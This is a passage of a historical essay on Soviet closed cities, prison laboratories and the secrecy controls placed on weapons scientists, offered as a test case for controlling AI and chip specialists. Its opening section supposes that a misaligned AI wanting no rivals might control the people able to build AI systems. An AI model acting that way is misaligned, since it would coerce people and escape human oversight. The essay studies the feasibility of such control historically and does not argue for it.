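# Soviet closed cities and the control of weapons scientists, as a test case for controlling AI and chip specialists

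## What system did the Soviet Union build to control its weapons scientists?

From about 1930 until its collapse in 1991, the Soviet Union kept many of its weapons specialists under special controls. Some worked as prisoners in design bureaus run by the security police. Others were free and fairly privileged employees who lived in fenced towns left off public maps. Wherever they worked, they handled secret papers through an office that answered to the security police. These arrangements overlapped, and Lavrentii Beria was involved in most of them. He took over the security police in 1938 and ran the prison design bureaus and later the atomic bomb project.

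Anyone who wants to prevent a technology might try to control only the few people able to build it. Such targeted control looks cheaper and less oppressive than population-wide control, which means watching and restricting a whole country or the whole world. It might be applied to people who build AI systems and advanced chips, either by a government or by a misaligned AI (one pursuing goals its makers and users did not intend) that wants no rivals. The Soviet Union tried something like this for sixty years, but it wanted its experts to produce weapons, whereas a controller who wants to prevent a technology has to stop experts from building it. The Soviet state housed, fed and equipped its experts so that they would build bombs, and they built a great many. In Hansard (1992), the record of the UK Parliament, a British minister put the former Soviet arsenal at 27,000 warheads or more.

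### The main terms

A closed city is a settlement centred on a weapons plant, a laboratory or a military site, where people need state permission to live or enter. Since 1992 Russian law has called such a place a ZATO, short for "closed administrative-territorial formation". Only some of them made nuclear weapons; others served the navy, the missile forces or the space programme. The official number reached 45 in 2009 and stood at 38 in 2019, but Siddiqi (2021), in *Atomized urbanism*, attributes the changes to administrative definitions, since the towns themselves changed little. Writers sometimes use the term more loosely for places such as Perm, which barred foreigners but let Soviet citizens come and go.

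A sharashka, or prison laboratory, was a research or design bureau that the security police ran and staffed with imprisoned scientists and engineers. The word comes from slang for a slapdash or bogus outfit. Officials preferred the term "special design bureau". The inmates did technical work under guard and were spared the hard labour of the ordinary camps.

Every Soviet enterprise had a First Department, the office that kept its secret papers. Harrison's *Secret Leviathan*, a history of Soviet secrecy, traces it to 1922, when every state enterprise, office and institute began to keep a "secret department". Party members staffed it and the security police set its rules. It became the "first department" in 1965. Party rules called for a record of each secret document and of everyone who sent, carried, received or kept it, from when it was written until it was destroyed or archived.

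The security police vetted people before granting them clearance, which was permission to see secret papers or hold a post that required access to them. Cleared employees were still supposed to learn only what their jobs demanded, a principle the Politburo, the party's top committee, had put in writing by May 1927. Harrison writes that in later decades the KGB also checked how enterprises stored and sent secret papers, scanned the workforce for security risks and investigated breaches.

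The security police changed its name often, and David-Fox (2023) lists eight acronyms for the years 1917 to 1991. The Cheka of 1917 became the GPU and then the OGPU in the 1920s. In 1934 the NKVD, the interior commissariat, absorbed it and ran both the police and the labour camps. State security split off again during the Second World War as the NKGB, which became the MGB in 1946. The interior ministry, now called the MVD, kept the camps and the prison laboratories. The two merged briefly after Stalin's death, and in 1954 the KGB took over state security, which it ran until 1991. Its internal functions then went to a new Russian Ministry of Security, according to Hansard.

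These controls on specialists rested on controls over everybody. By Harrison's figures, state and cooperative enterprises produced about a third of national output in 1924, nearly half in 1928 and 99 percent in 1937, though he thinks the last figure is somewhat too high because it includes the peasants' private plots. A physicist who fell out with the state therefore had almost no other possible employer. For decades, censors kept major facts out of print, including the existence of some cities. The authorities also held back long-distance dialling, so most calls between towns still went through an operator in 1971. In 1970, the average Soviet citizen made fewer than two long-distance calls, compared with 35 in the United States and 99 in Sweden. Weapons specialists lived under both these general controls and their own special rules, which makes it hard to say how the special rules would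 have worked by themselves.

### From the first prison bureaus to the KGB

The prison laboratories grew out of a campaign against engineers. For the Shakhty trial of 1928, the security police, the OGPU, arrested 53 "bourgeois specialists" and accused them of counter-revolution, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Russia's century of scientific autarky*. The court sentenced 11 to death, and five of them were shot. The usual charge in such cases was "wrecking", or industrial sabotage. But the country was trying to industrialise and could not spare its engineers. On 15 May 1930 the OGPU and the Supreme Council of the National Economy, which ran industry, issued a secret circular directing convicted wreckers to work on OGPU premises, with the books, materials and instruments they needed.

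Not all of the early bureaus worked on weapons. In 1931-32, imprisoned architects at a bureau in a Leningrad detention centre designed the security police's headquarters in the city, according to the Saint Petersburg Encyclopaedia.

The mass arrests of 1937-38 brought in many more scientists and engineers, including the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and the rocket engineer Sergei Korolev. In 1938 Beria gathered the prison bureaus into a single NKVD department, called the Fourth Special Department from 1941. By then the police could also use arrests to recruit workers. David-Fox (2016), in *From Bounded to Juxtapositional*, an introduction to new research on the camps, reports that they targeted people in professions useful to the camp economy, such as geologists, whom they "recruited" by arresting them and sending them to work in mining. David-Fox attributes the practice to an illusion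 that forced labour cost nothing.

The Soviet Union organised its atomic bomb work differently. The programme began in February 1943, when the government set up Laboratory No. 2 under the physicist Igor Kurchatov, but it stayed small until the Americans bombed Hiroshima. Two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, the State Defence Committee created a Special Committee under Beria to build a Soviet bomb. By the end of the month, the government had added a First Main Directorate to run the work from day to day. According to *New Perspectives on Russia's Ten Secret Cities* (Bukharin, Cochran and Norris, 1999), the directorate could call on almost unlimited people and materials. It took over dozens of existing institutes and factories and began building towns.

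Sarov was the first weapon-design centre. On 13 April 1946 the government founded Design Bureau No. 11 there, on the lands of a former monastery about 400 kilometres from Moscow. Scientists began work in the spring of 1947, and security forces started work on the perimeter that summer. Officials also erased the name Sarov from maps and documents that year. By 1948 the town was cut off. Its cover name, Arzamas-16, combined the name of a town some distance away with a postal number, and the other nuclear cities were named the same way. The number was originally 60, but the authorities feared that it hinted at the location, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Closed Cities* (2017).

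Labour-camp prisoners did much of the work of building the closed cities. Siddiqi argues that the cities also took from the camps their physical isolation and the habit of hiding places behind code words. Most of the scientists inside, though, were employees with good pay and access to well-stocked shops. For a few years the closed cities and the prison laboratories ran side by side. The first Soviet nuclear test took place in August 1949, and ten weeks later an MVD order extended the prison laboratories to a wide range of civilian research.

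Stalin died in March 1953, Beria fell that June, and the Fourth Special Department closed the same year. The state stopped imprisoning its weapon designers as convicts, but its fenced nuclear cities kept growing. A new ministry, given the deliberately bland name of Medium Machine Building, took charge of them in 1953. Siddiqi cites a decree of 17 March 1954 that gave five of the settlements the formal status of cities. In 1955 the ministry organised a second weapon-design institute, at Snezhinsk in the Urals, and staffed it at the start with roughly a third of the people from Sarov's design centre. Bukharin and colleagues list several reasons for a second centre: it would share the load, it might survive a war that destroyed the first, and its designers could check the work of their colleagues at Sarov.

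This second system, in which the KGB supervised secrecy, lasted until the Soviet Union ended. Nuclear work peaked in the early 1980s. From 1989 the authorities let Russian journalists, and sometimes foreigners, into several sites for limited visits. In November 1991 the Japanese newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* printed a list of the ten nuclear cities, apparently from a classified Soviet document. The government acknowledged the cities in 1992.

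### The ten nuclear cities and their people

Highly enriched uranium and plutonium sustain the chain reaction in a bomb, and tritium, a form of hydrogen, boosts the explosion. The cities divided the work of making these materials, designing warheads and assembling them. The table is based on Bukharin and colleagues.

| City | Soviet code name | What it made |
|---|---|---|
| Sarov | Arzamas-16 | Warhead designs; finished warheads |
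| Snezhinsk | Chelyabinsk-70 | Warhead designs |
| Lesnoy | Sverdlovsk-45 | Finished warheads |
| Zarechny | Penza-19 | Finished warheads |
| Trekhgorny | Zlatoust-36 | Finished warheads |
| Ozersk | Chelyabinsk-65 | Plutonium and tritium; warhead components |
| Seversk | Tomsk-7 | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium; warhead components |
| Zheleznogorsk | Krasnoyarsk-26 | Plutonium |
| Zelenogorsk | Krasnoyarsk-45 | Highly enriched uranium |
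| Novouralsk | Sverdlovsk-44 | Highly enriched uranium |

Part of the nuclear weapons complex was outside the closed cities. A plant in Angarsk, an open city in Siberia, also enriched uranium, and one institute in Moscow designed warheads.

About 700,000 people lived in the ten cities at the end of the Soviet period. The list in *Yomiuri Shimbun* gave 705,800, and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that others later confirmed the document as authentic. Counts from the following decade range from 600,000 to about 750,000. Bukharin and colleagues give the highest figure, for 1999. Frontline's *Structure of Nuclear Facilities in Russia*, a page from an American television series, gives 732,000. Sokova's *Russia's Ten Nuclear Cities* gives the lowest, which is originally from a 1998 Russian newspaper article.

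Most residents were children, pensioners, teachers, shop staff and others who did not work on weapons. Bukharin and colleagues estimate that 130,000 people worked at the nuclear facilities in 1999, about one resident in six, and that half of them worked on defence programmes. The share was probably higher in Soviet times, since the plants had shed staff by 1999. Sarov's design institute, for example, shrank from 25,000 employees at its peak in the 1980s to about 18,000.

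The clearance system extended far beyond the ten cities. By the late 1980s, the nuclear complex included about 150 institutes and plants across the country, with more than a million employees. SIPRI cites a CIA estimate that about 900,000 people, civilian and military, held clearances to work with nuclear weapons.

Far fewer people knew how to design a weapon. The same CIA estimate put their number at 2,000, with another 3,000 to 5,000 people highly skilled in producing plutonium or enriched uranium. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup* reports that the agency's director, Robert Gates, told a Senate committee in January 1992 that there were one or two thousand designers. The British government, in the Hansard answer, counted 10,000 to 15,000 scientists with some knowledge of weapons production, of whom 2,000 to 3,000 had access to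 the most sensitive information. In a 1992 interview that SIPRI quotes, Robert Gallucci, then a senior US State Department official, thought that probably no more than 100 to 200 people had the full range of knowledge needed to direct a weapons programme from design to deployment. Some thousands more knew one part of the weapon well enough to be extremely useful to a country that wanted one.

Outsiders made these estimates when Western governments feared that the experts would sell their skills abroad, and the estimates do not all count the same thing. Still, they agree fairly well that at most a few thousand people had real design knowledge. If the number was between 1,000 and 3,000, the ten cities held roughly 230 to 700 residents for every person who could design a bomb.

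## How did a closed city hold its residents?

The fence around a nuclear city enclosed both weapon designers and shop assistants. In the late 1940s, residents could leave only in an emergency. By the 1980s they came and went, and the fence mainly kept outsiders out of the town, which had unusually good shops.

The physicist G. V. Valsky arrived just before Stalin's death and saw part of this change. *100 месяцев в Челябинске-40* ("100 Months in Chelyabinsk-40"; Valsky, 2005) describes his work from February 1953 to June 1961 at the plutonium plant in what is now Ozersk. The town's code name was then Chelyabinsk-40 and later became Chelyabinsk-65.

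### A physicist's journey to Chelyabinsk-40

In January 1953, Valsky graduated from Leningrad State University and went to Moscow with his classmates to learn where the state would send them. Some had made informal arrangements with institutes in Leningrad or Moscow, but officials had already settled most placements. As far as Valsky could tell, only bad health could still change the decision. Doctors called him back three or four times because of his high white blood cell count, then declared him fit.

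Managers had little more freedom to choose their staff than graduates had to choose their jobs. In April 1948 Beria's Special Committee summoned B. G. Muzrukov, the director of the Chelyabinsk-40 plant, to Moscow because he had talked to a laboratory manager at another factory about a transfer before anyone had vetted the man for the plant. The man already had clearance for state secrets, but the committee still gave Muzrukov a severe reprimand and threatened to prosecute him if he broke the rules again.

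Valsky's travel papers did not mention where he was going. An official told him to memorise an address in Chelyabinsk, ring the bell there and ask for the head of the office. There he met three other graduates, and the staff gave them spoken instructions and train tickets to Kyshtym, a small town about five hours away. About fifteen newcomers gathered in Kyshtym. The next morning they filled in detailed questionnaires and boarded a bus. Frost covered the windows, but Valsky noticed the sun moving from one side to the other and guessed that the bus was circling through the streets. Then it sped up and stopped at a checkpoint, where guards examined everyone's passports and papers.

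Residents had to sign a secrecy pledge, and a decree of 9 June 1947 made it a crime to disclose anything about atomic work. A year later the police seized a private notebook from an engineer named N. V. Yeroshkin and charged him under the decree. More than three months of investigation failed to confirm the charges, but a court still sentenced him to a year of corrective labour, with a fifth of his wages withheld. It later turned out that his notes contained no secrets and had nothing to do with his job.

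Censors read the letters residents sent and received. Valsky recalls lectures to staff about typical mistakes. In one example, young builders had written that they did not understand why they had to mix cadmium into concrete. Cadmium absorbs neutrons, so a physicist who read the letter could have guessed what they were building.

Sarov's residents also had a false postal address, a Moscow post-office box, and were registered as living in Moscow. In 1952 officials proposed naming Sarov the "Out-of-Town District of Moscow" and Ozersk the "Proletarian District of Chelyabinsk". Neither Moscow nor Chelyabinsk had a district of that name, so anyone looking for one would attract police attention. The government dropped the idea and in 1954 gave most of the towns their present names, which it kept secret.

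### Fences inside fences

The controls around Chelyabinsk-40 began well outside the town. A restricted zone extended 25 kilometres, and aircraft could not fly over the plant. In March 1948 the general in charge of security complained that colleges, sanatoria and holiday homes were drawing too many strangers to the nearby towns of Kyshtym and Kasli. Local officials had to move 18 institutions at short notice.

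Planners also considered whether enemy pilots could spot the site. The physicist Igor Kurchatov rejected one location because steam from the cooling towers would reveal it in winter. He preferred the shore of Lake Kyzyltash. A. P. Zavenyagin, a senior official, objected that the lake would serve as a landmark. Kurchatov replied that the district was full of lakes with the same outline, and his choice prevailed.

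In July 1947, the Special Committee ordered the isolation of the nuclear sites and the land set aside for their towns. Two rows of barbed wire went up around each town, along with air defences. At Chelyabinsk-40, a long stretch of the boundary crossed Lake Irtyash, with the wire on the far shore. Valsky writes that in summer, guards in fast boats watched for swimmers and rowers who crossed a line of buoys.

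The plants stood apart from the housing in small, widely spaced groups, each with its own fence and guards. Only a few dozen people had access to all the workshops. Nearly everyone else had a pass for one workplace and had to follow a set route to the gate or face penalties. Anyone who lost a pass could expect a severe reprimand, a lost bonus or a ban on leaving town for two or three months.

The plant director was formally in charge of this territory because these towns had no elected councils until the mid-1950s. In practice, a government plenipotentiary held much of the power. He was an officer of the interior ministry or the security police, approved by Beria and answerable to him personally. At Chelyabinsk-40 this was Lieutenant General I. M. Tkachenko, who had complained about the sanatoria. Valsky learned that a large number of people in the town worked only on security. He knew three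 of them, two as neighbours in his hostel and one as captain of the pistol-shooting team.

Prisoners also lived inside the perimeter. Valsky sometimes waited five minutes or more while a column of them passed in grey work clothes with dozens of guards. Free residents could not have any contact with prisoners or with "special settlers", people the state had deported and confined to a particular area. In 1949 the party expelled a bathhouse cashier, a widow with two children, because she had married a German special settler and would not leave him.

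The state treated the prisoners who built these towns more harshly than it treated the physicists. About 10,000 prisoners worked on the first settlement at Sarov. Afterward, the authorities forced most of them to settle in the Soviet Far East to keep them from talking about what they had built. A builder knew much less than a weapon designer, but the state could replace him, so it had less reason to treat him well.

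### Getting out for a day, or for good

In the early years, officials took away the specialists' passports and let employees out of town only in exceptional circumstances. Gateway to Russia's *5 facts about closed towns in the USSR & Russia* lists these circumstances as the death of a close relative, urgent medical treatment and natural disasters. An applicant had to prove the need for the trip, set out the route and promise secrecy. Officials also gave travellers a cover story to use once past the checkpoint.

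A permit signed by the director of Chelyabinsk-40 had no effect without Tkachenko's approval. One elderly woman needed signatures from both men and from B. L. Vannikov, who ran the country's atomic industry.

Stalin died a month after Valsky started work, and some of Valsky's colleagues hoped for easier rules. That spring his classmate Zhenya Litvinenko asked to visit his fiancée in Leningrad, whom he had promised to marry as soon as he was settled in a job. Officials refused, and they also refused to bring her to Chelyabinsk-40, because they invited only people with skills the town needed, and only after a long vetting. They told him that by the time her vetting was finished, he would have fallen in love with someone local who had already been cleared. Litvinenko did fall in love with a local woman, and soon afterwards he invited Valsky to their wedding.

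A Gateway to Russia article dates the first real easing to 1954, when residents began to get permission to leave without much paperwork. In 1957 the authorities introduced long-term passes. At first these allowed one trip out of town a week, and a resident who came back late could lose the pass for three months. The article gives no source for either date, but 1954 is more secure than 1957 because it fits other evidence. Valsky saw no change by the spring of 1953, Beria fell from power that June, and residents had almost no contact with close relatives outside until the middle of the decade.

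The cover stories lasted much longer than the travel ban. Nadezhda Kutepova, who was born in Ozersk, spent her summer holidays in the 1970s and 1980s with her grandmother outside the town. Her parents told her never to say where she came from, and to get away from anyone who asked. Her birth certificate and passport list Chelyabinsk as her birthplace.

A weekly pass did not allow anyone to resign and move away. Some of Sarov's first scientists later admitted that they had never meant to stay and had hoped to go home after the first bomb exploded. The state gave leading scientists and managers, but not ordinary scientists and engineers, flats in Moscow and summer houses nearby that they could visit. To attract younger people, recruiters later promised a Moscow flat and a *propiska*, the residence permit that Soviet citizens needed to live there legally. Some prominent scientists, however,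 left Sarov to keep their Moscow permits.

The authorities could also force people out. The security police listened to telephone calls and kept track of private conversations, and someone who said the wrong thing might get a warning, lose their job or have to leave the town. Expulsion was a serious threat only if people preferred to live inside.

### What the state offered in return

Residents had good reason to prefer life in a closed city. Stalin told Kurchatov that the country was poor, but not too poor for a few people to live well, with their own dachas and cars, according to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington.

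The preface to Kuznetsov (2008), *Закрытые города Урала* ("Closed Cities of the Urals"), describes a deliberate policy of freeing specialists from everyday worries. The state gave them housing and supplied food at the level set for Moscow. It paid them far more than other industries did, and some prizes made their winners rouble millionaires. Gateway to Russia gives a lower figure for the staff as a whole, an extra 15 to 20 percent. Valsky started on 1,200 roubles, plus supplements for hazardous work and special conditions, and felt almost rich.

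The goods probably gave residents a stronger reason to stay than the extra money did, since a higher wage was of limited use in most Soviet towns when the shops were empty. One family moved to Krasnoyarsk-26 during perestroika, in the late 1980s, when the father got a job there. A member of the family remembered overflowing shelves in the closed town at a time when the rest of the country had food shortages and enormous queues.

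The towns were also pleasant to live in. Chelyabinsk-40 had free buses timed to the shifts, boats for hire, a sailing club and a beach with specially laid sand. Sarov's leading scientists lived in spacious villas surrounded by greenery, usually two families to a house. By the early 1960s the town had a hospital, schools, a cinema and a house of culture. Crime was below the national average.

Medical care was better than elsewhere, partly because the work was dangerous, but secrecy meant that workers could not count on an honest diagnosis. In the early years, doctors at the nuclear plants could not write "radiation sickness" in a patient's records. They had to write "vegetative-vascular dystonia of the second degree", a vague term for a nervous disorder.

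### Did residents want the fence?

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the people of Ozersk voted to keep their fences and guards. The Wilson Center reports that they preferred the security of a closed city to freedom of movement, and that most had already been content to give up rights for material comfort in Soviet times. When Russian newspapers nicknamed the nuclear cities "Beria's reserves" and called for them to be opened, some nuclear scientists objected that opening them would endanger nuclear security.

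By then the fence restricted residents far less than it had in 1950. They could travel, and the fence still kept out strangers and some of the rising crime outside. When state funding fell in the 1990s and wages went unpaid, residents may have valued these advantages even more. The vote also left out the prisoners who had built the city and anyone who had hated it enough to leave.

Residents' opinions in Stalin's time are harder to judge, because people who knew that the police were reading their letters had good reason to keep quiet. The lack of recorded protest therefore proves little. New residents of the Urals cities seem to have resented the rules most when they first arrived, then grown used to them. Many also believed that their work protected the country from an American attack. Some did complain in writing, even to the party's Central Committee, but about practical matters. They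 had trouble getting pensions and state benefits because they had no proper town council.

The appeal of a closed city also depended on how bad things were elsewhere. Well-stocked shops meant a great deal in 1988, but ordinary Russian shops are now well stocked too. In 2025 Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, acknowledged that Sarov did not attract young people from Moscow, and it was trying to recruit from regional universities instead.

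### Ozersk and Richland

In *Plutopia* (2013), the American historian Kate Brown compares Ozersk with Richland, the Washington State town that housed workers from the Hanford plutonium plant. She argues that both governments bought their workers' loyalty with a middle-class life while failing to protect their health. *Plutonium Towns in the Cold War*, Hamblin's 2014 review of the book, summarises her evidence. In Richland, the government and its contractors, DuPont and General Electric, put more into amenities and consumer comforts than into protecting health. The trade was similar in Ozersk, which was far better supplied than most Soviet towns but had badly polluted surroundings. Physics World's *Personal reflections on Plutopia* summarises her argument that high wages and subsidies created a loyalty that helped to hide how much damage the plants had done.

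People in Richland often defended the plant against critics. They treated whistleblowers as "moles" and visiting environmentalists as the enemy. Residents panicked when the Atomic Energy Commission, the government agency that owned the plant, began to shut down operations. An American who disliked this could take a job in another state. If Brown is right, good pay and a comfortable town can keep people quiet even when they are free to leave.

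That suggests that comfort can substitute for coercion, and the history of Ozersk partly supports the idea. The Soviet state relaxed the travel rules in the 1950s, and its nuclear cities kept growing. Six of the main settlements had a total of about 95,000 residents in December 1952, and by 1991 the ten cities had about 700,000. But residents still needed passes, the police still read their mail, and the state still controlled jobs, housing and foreign travel. Comfort replaced the ban on ordinary trips out of town, but nobody tested whether it could have replaced these other controls.

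In Ozersk the checkpoints and the well-stocked shops also depended on each other. Without checkpoints, anyone could have come to shop, and in a country short of food the shelves would soon have emptied. Access to these goods gave residents a reason to put up with the checkpoints. Richland did not need this arrangement, because Americans could buy much the same things in the next town.

Hamblin admires the book and finds the comparison worthwhile, but he finds it unclear whom Brown holds responsible. She sometimes describes governments deceiving their workers, and sometimes workers ignoring the danger because they liked their lives. The difference matters here because workers who accepted the risk for good pay made a bargain only if they knew about it. The false diagnoses show that workers in the Soviet plants were deceived, at least in the early years. Hamblin adds that some official reassurance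 may have come from compartmentalisation, with officials taking responsibility only for their own plant or district.

He also asks how Brown decided whom to believe when accounts conflicted. She relied partly on interviews, gave some of the speakers pseudonyms, and wrote that one Ozersk resident seemed to be a "classic unreliable narrator". Hamblin also objects that she describes the 1957 explosion near Ozersk as nuclear, although Russian officials say it was chemical. These objections weaken claims about what residents privately knew and why they kept quiet, which depend more heavily on memory, but they don't undermine the evidence that the towns were privileged.

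### Closed cities today

The fences outlasted the Soviet Union, but guards and passes did not always keep people out. *The Closed Nuclear Cities* (Sokova 2008) reports that in about 2002 an intruder could use a fake identity card, bribe a guard or climb through a hole in the wire. In February 2002, Greenpeace activists, a member of parliament and a television crew entered Zheleznogorsk through a hole and reached a storage site for spent nuclear fuel. The next month, police in the Urals arrested three armed men for arms trafficking. One of them had a valid pass to Lesnoy, a warhead-assembly city, which he had kept since his family lived there many years earlier.

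Around 2000, President Vladimir Putin spoke favourably of opening the nuclear cities once their plants had proper safeguards. The government's attitude soon changed, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 made opening them even less likely. Visitors still need a permit and a good reason, such as a close relative in the town or a work contract. *Особенности правового статуса личности на территории закрытого административно-территориального образования* (Nudnenko, 2025), a Russian study of the legal status of people in these towns, describes continuing limits on their constitutional rights.

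Russia gave the closed cities legal status in 1992 and listed 47 settlements with about 1.5 million residents, according to *Архипелаг «ЗАТО»* (1997) ("The ZATO Archipelago"). Ten belonged to the atomic ministry and 37 to the defence ministry. Official statistics counted these residents in other parts of the country until the government published the cities' populations in 1994. *Russia's Closed Cities as Tourist Destinations* (Aftergood, 2011) quotes a count of 42. There were 38 in 2019 and still 38 on 1 January 2021, according to Gateway to Russia. The defence ministry had 23 of these, three housed aerospace enterprises, one had a laser test range and one had a company that built underground installations. The other ten were the nuclear cities, all still closed.

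## How did the prison laboratories work, and what did they produce?

Unlike the salaried specialists in the closed cities, those in the prison laboratories had been convicted, usually on invented charges. One of the better documented laboratories was in Kazan, on the Volga, where prisoners worked on aircraft engines during the Second World War. *Labour equivalent to a feat* (Nuriev, 2020) reconstructs its history from archives and the memoirs of two former inmates, Vasily Lapshin and Meyer Mordukhovich.

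### From arrest to the drawing board

Lapshin was an engineer at a Leningrad factory where his brother-in-law, a German citizen named Erich Demesh, also worked. The NKVD suspected Demesh of industrial espionage and called Lapshin in to ask what the two men talked about. He repeated some family conversations, and a month later he was under investigation too. The NKVD arrested him in November 1936 and held him for two years before he learned his sentence, which was five years in the labour camps. He went to a camp at Kotlas in the north, then to prisons in Gorky and Moscow, and then to Kazan. Nuriev writes that many inmates followed a similar route, and he has found no sign that any of the bureaus held ordinary criminals.

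Engineering problems led to other arrests. Aleksei Charomsky had designed a diesel engine for bombers that on paper matched the power of a German one. Faults appeared when a factory at Tushino, near Moscow, began to make it. The factory and the design institute blamed each other, and the police arrested Charomsky and several of his assistants. The NKVD then decided that the air force needed the engine urgently, so it put Charomsky in charge of a prison bureau at the same factory and told him to finish the engine.

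His case fits one of the explanations in *Причины массовых политических репрессий против инженерно-конструкторских кадров в авиапромышленности СССР в 1937 г.* (2021), a Russian article on the arrests of aviation engineers. It attributes the arrests partly to hostility towards educated people and towards specialists trained under the tsar. It also points to the state's financing of risky projects that it could not afford. A charge of sabotage gave officials someone to blame when a project failed.

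The police searched the whole camp system for people with the right training to staff the Kazan bureau, and did the same for other projects. In February 1945, according to *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, the NKVD decided to send geologists, chemists, mechanics and other qualified prisoners from various camps to a new uranium-mining enterprise in Central Asia.

For someone in a camp, a transfer to a design bureau could be a rescue. *Science in the Sharashki*, a popular article in Lateral, quotes Lev Kopelev, a literary scholar who spent several years in a prison laboratory, or sharashka. By his account, interrogators beat a man until he believed they could do anything to him, then presented ten years in a sharashka as an act of generosity. There he worked in a warm room, slept on a mattress with a sheet and ate better than many free people.

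The Kazan prisoners answered to both the aviation commissariat (ministry) and the NKVD. The commissariat set their technical tasks, and the factory director gave them orders. The NKVD's Fourth Special Department supplied the guards and the head of the bureau. Its officers had some technical education, but Nuriev writes that they often understood little of what the prisoners were designing.

Free employees did the junior technical work. They signed a pledge to talk to prisoners only about work, never about politics or the prisoners' past lives. They were allowed to know a prisoner's first name and patronymic, but not his surname. Kopelev remembered this form of address, the polite one in Russian, as a mark of respect. In Kazan it also kept the designers anonymous.

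Food was an everyday reward. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn based his novel *In the First Circle* on his time in a prison laboratory, and in it professors get forty grams of butter and engineers get twenty. Prisoners could exchange censored letters with their families, but visits were rare. The greatest reward was early release, and the greatest threat was a return to the ordinary camps. Solzhenitsyn left his laboratory in 1950 for a hard-labour camp in Kazakhstan, where he laid bricks.

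Good work did not guarantee a prisoner's release. In June 1945 the director of the Kazan factory asked the authorities to free seven prisoners who had improved one of its engines, clear their records and assign them to his factory. They already held responsible posts there, including deputy head of production. Nuriev assumes that the request succeeded but found no reply in the archives. Lapshin's five-year sentence, counted from his arrest, should have ended in 1941, but he was still a prisoner in 1943, when the NKVD moved him to Kresty, a Leningrad prison with its own design bureau.

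### How many bureaus and prisoners were there?

Asif Siddiqi has written the most substantial study of the prison laboratories, and David-Fox summarises its findings. The laboratories came in three waves, in the early 1930s, in the Great Terror of 1937-38 and in the late 1940s, each coinciding with a purge of educated people. During the first wave, the police clashed with industrial managers over the use of imprisoned specialists. After 1931 the state eased its campaign against engineers and disbanded the laboratories for a time.

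Some bureaus survived this pause. In 1931 the OGPU took over a convent in Suzdal, and the next year it set up a laboratory there. About nineteen specialists in plague and tularaemia, another infectious disease, worked there on biological weapons. The laboratory operated until 1936. Reznikova's *Sharashki* lists a bureau that opened at a Leningrad shipyard in 1933.

Most of the bureaus with known headcounts were small. Nuriev estimates that 25 to 35 imprisoned specialists passed through the Kazan engine bureau, alongside 20 to 25 free employees. Charomsky's bureau at Tushino had 65 specialists, by Lapshin's count, and one at Rybinsk had about 100 prisoners. A second Kazan bureau, which worked on gunpowder, had at most 40 people, including free staff. These figures come largely from memoirs, because many files are still closed.

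Nuriev says only that hundreds of imprisoned specialists across the country went on working in the bureaus after the war. Soviet camps, colonies and prisons held about two million people at the start of 1947, so if Nuriev is right, the bureaus employed fewer than one prisoner in a thousand. Many other engineers and scientists were in ordinary camps, where they felled trees or dug for gold.

### Tupolev's aircraft bureau

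Andrei Tupolev was the country's leading aircraft designer when the NKVD arrested him in October 1937. It also arrested many of his colleagues and eventually put them to work in the Moscow building that his design bureau had occupied before the arrests.

The prisoners worked in separate teams. Vladimir Petlyakov, who had led the design of a heavy bomber under Tupolev before their arrest, began with a high-altitude fighter. In 1940 the authorities told his team to turn it into a dive bomber. This became the Pe-2, one of the main Soviet bombers of the war, and factories built more than 11,000. Tupolev's team designed a larger bomber, the Tu-2, which first flew in January 1941, and factories built more than 2,000. The state freed Petlyakov in 1940 and Tupolev in July 1941, a month after Germany invaded.

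These excellent aircraft are the best evidence that a prison bureau could do first-rate engineering. But the NKVD had acquired a team that had worked together for years and already knew how to design bombers. Tupolev had been producing successful aircraft since the 1920s, and he continued to do so for decades after his release.

### The Kazan engine bureau

The Kazan bureau grew out of a 1939 project for a 24-cylinder aircraft engine, which the designers planned to build by coupling two smaller engines. The 24-cylinder engine never reached mass production. The bureau did more useful work on the VK-105, which factories were already making. With water injection and changes to the ignition, the VK-105 could run on cheaper, lower-octane fuel, and test aircraft gained 30 to 40 kilometres an hour.

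In the autumn of 1941, Charomsky's group moved from Tushino to Kazan as the German army advanced. The group had already improved his diesel engine, and after his release a version bearing his initials went into long-range bombers. Nuriev also credits the group with the basis for the T-34 tank's diesel engine. This is doubtful, because a Kharkov team under Konstantin Chelpan, whom the NKVD shot in 1938, had already developed that engine.

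Kazan's most famous inmates were Valentin Glushko, an engine designer, and Sergei Korolev, who later ran the Soviet space programme. Both had worked at a rocket institute in Moscow. The state executed the institute's patron, Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, in June 1937, and the purge then spread to its staff. RussianSpaceWeb reports that the director and his deputy were among those executed, while Glushko and Korolev received long sentences. Korolev was sent to the gold mines of Kolyma in the far north-east. According to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, he lost most of his teeth during his months there, which also left him with kidney trouble and a heart condition that shortened his life. The NKVD later moved him to Tupolev's bureau, and then to Kazan.

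Glushko had been in Kazan since 1940, developing a small liquid-fuelled rocket engine to give propeller aircraft a burst of extra speed. In January 1943 Korolev took charge of the group that fitted it to a Pe-2, and test flights began that summer. The electric ignition was unreliable, so the designers changed to a fuel that ignited by itself. Leaking pipes still caused fires, and the rocket exploded in flight more than once. A fighter with the booster eventually reached 805 kilometres an hour, but turbojets soon made such boosters obsolete, and production ended in January 1946.

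The Pe-2 installation was less of a breakthrough than the aviation commissariat's reports suggested. The reports described it as the first of its kind, achieved by the prisoners without outside experience to guide them. But Germany had flown a rocket aircraft in 1939, and in February 1940, while Korolev was still a prisoner, engineers in Moscow flew a rocket glider he had designed before his arrest.

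In the spring of 1944, the state ended the prison regime at the Kazan engine bureau and transferred the bureau to the aviation commissariat. Glushko was released on 27 July, and Korolev also went free that summer. Their release seems more likely to have been a reward for the booster than a result of Stalin's interest in the German V-2 missile, to which War on the Rocks attributes it. The bureau had changed hands months before the first V-2s hit Paris and London in September, and both men received state decorations for the booster in 1945.

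### Marfino and the end of the system

Solzhenitsyn and Kopelev met in a former seminary at Marfino, on the northern edge of Moscow. Prisoners and free specialists there were trying to build a telephone that would protect the calls of Stalin and other leaders from eavesdroppers.

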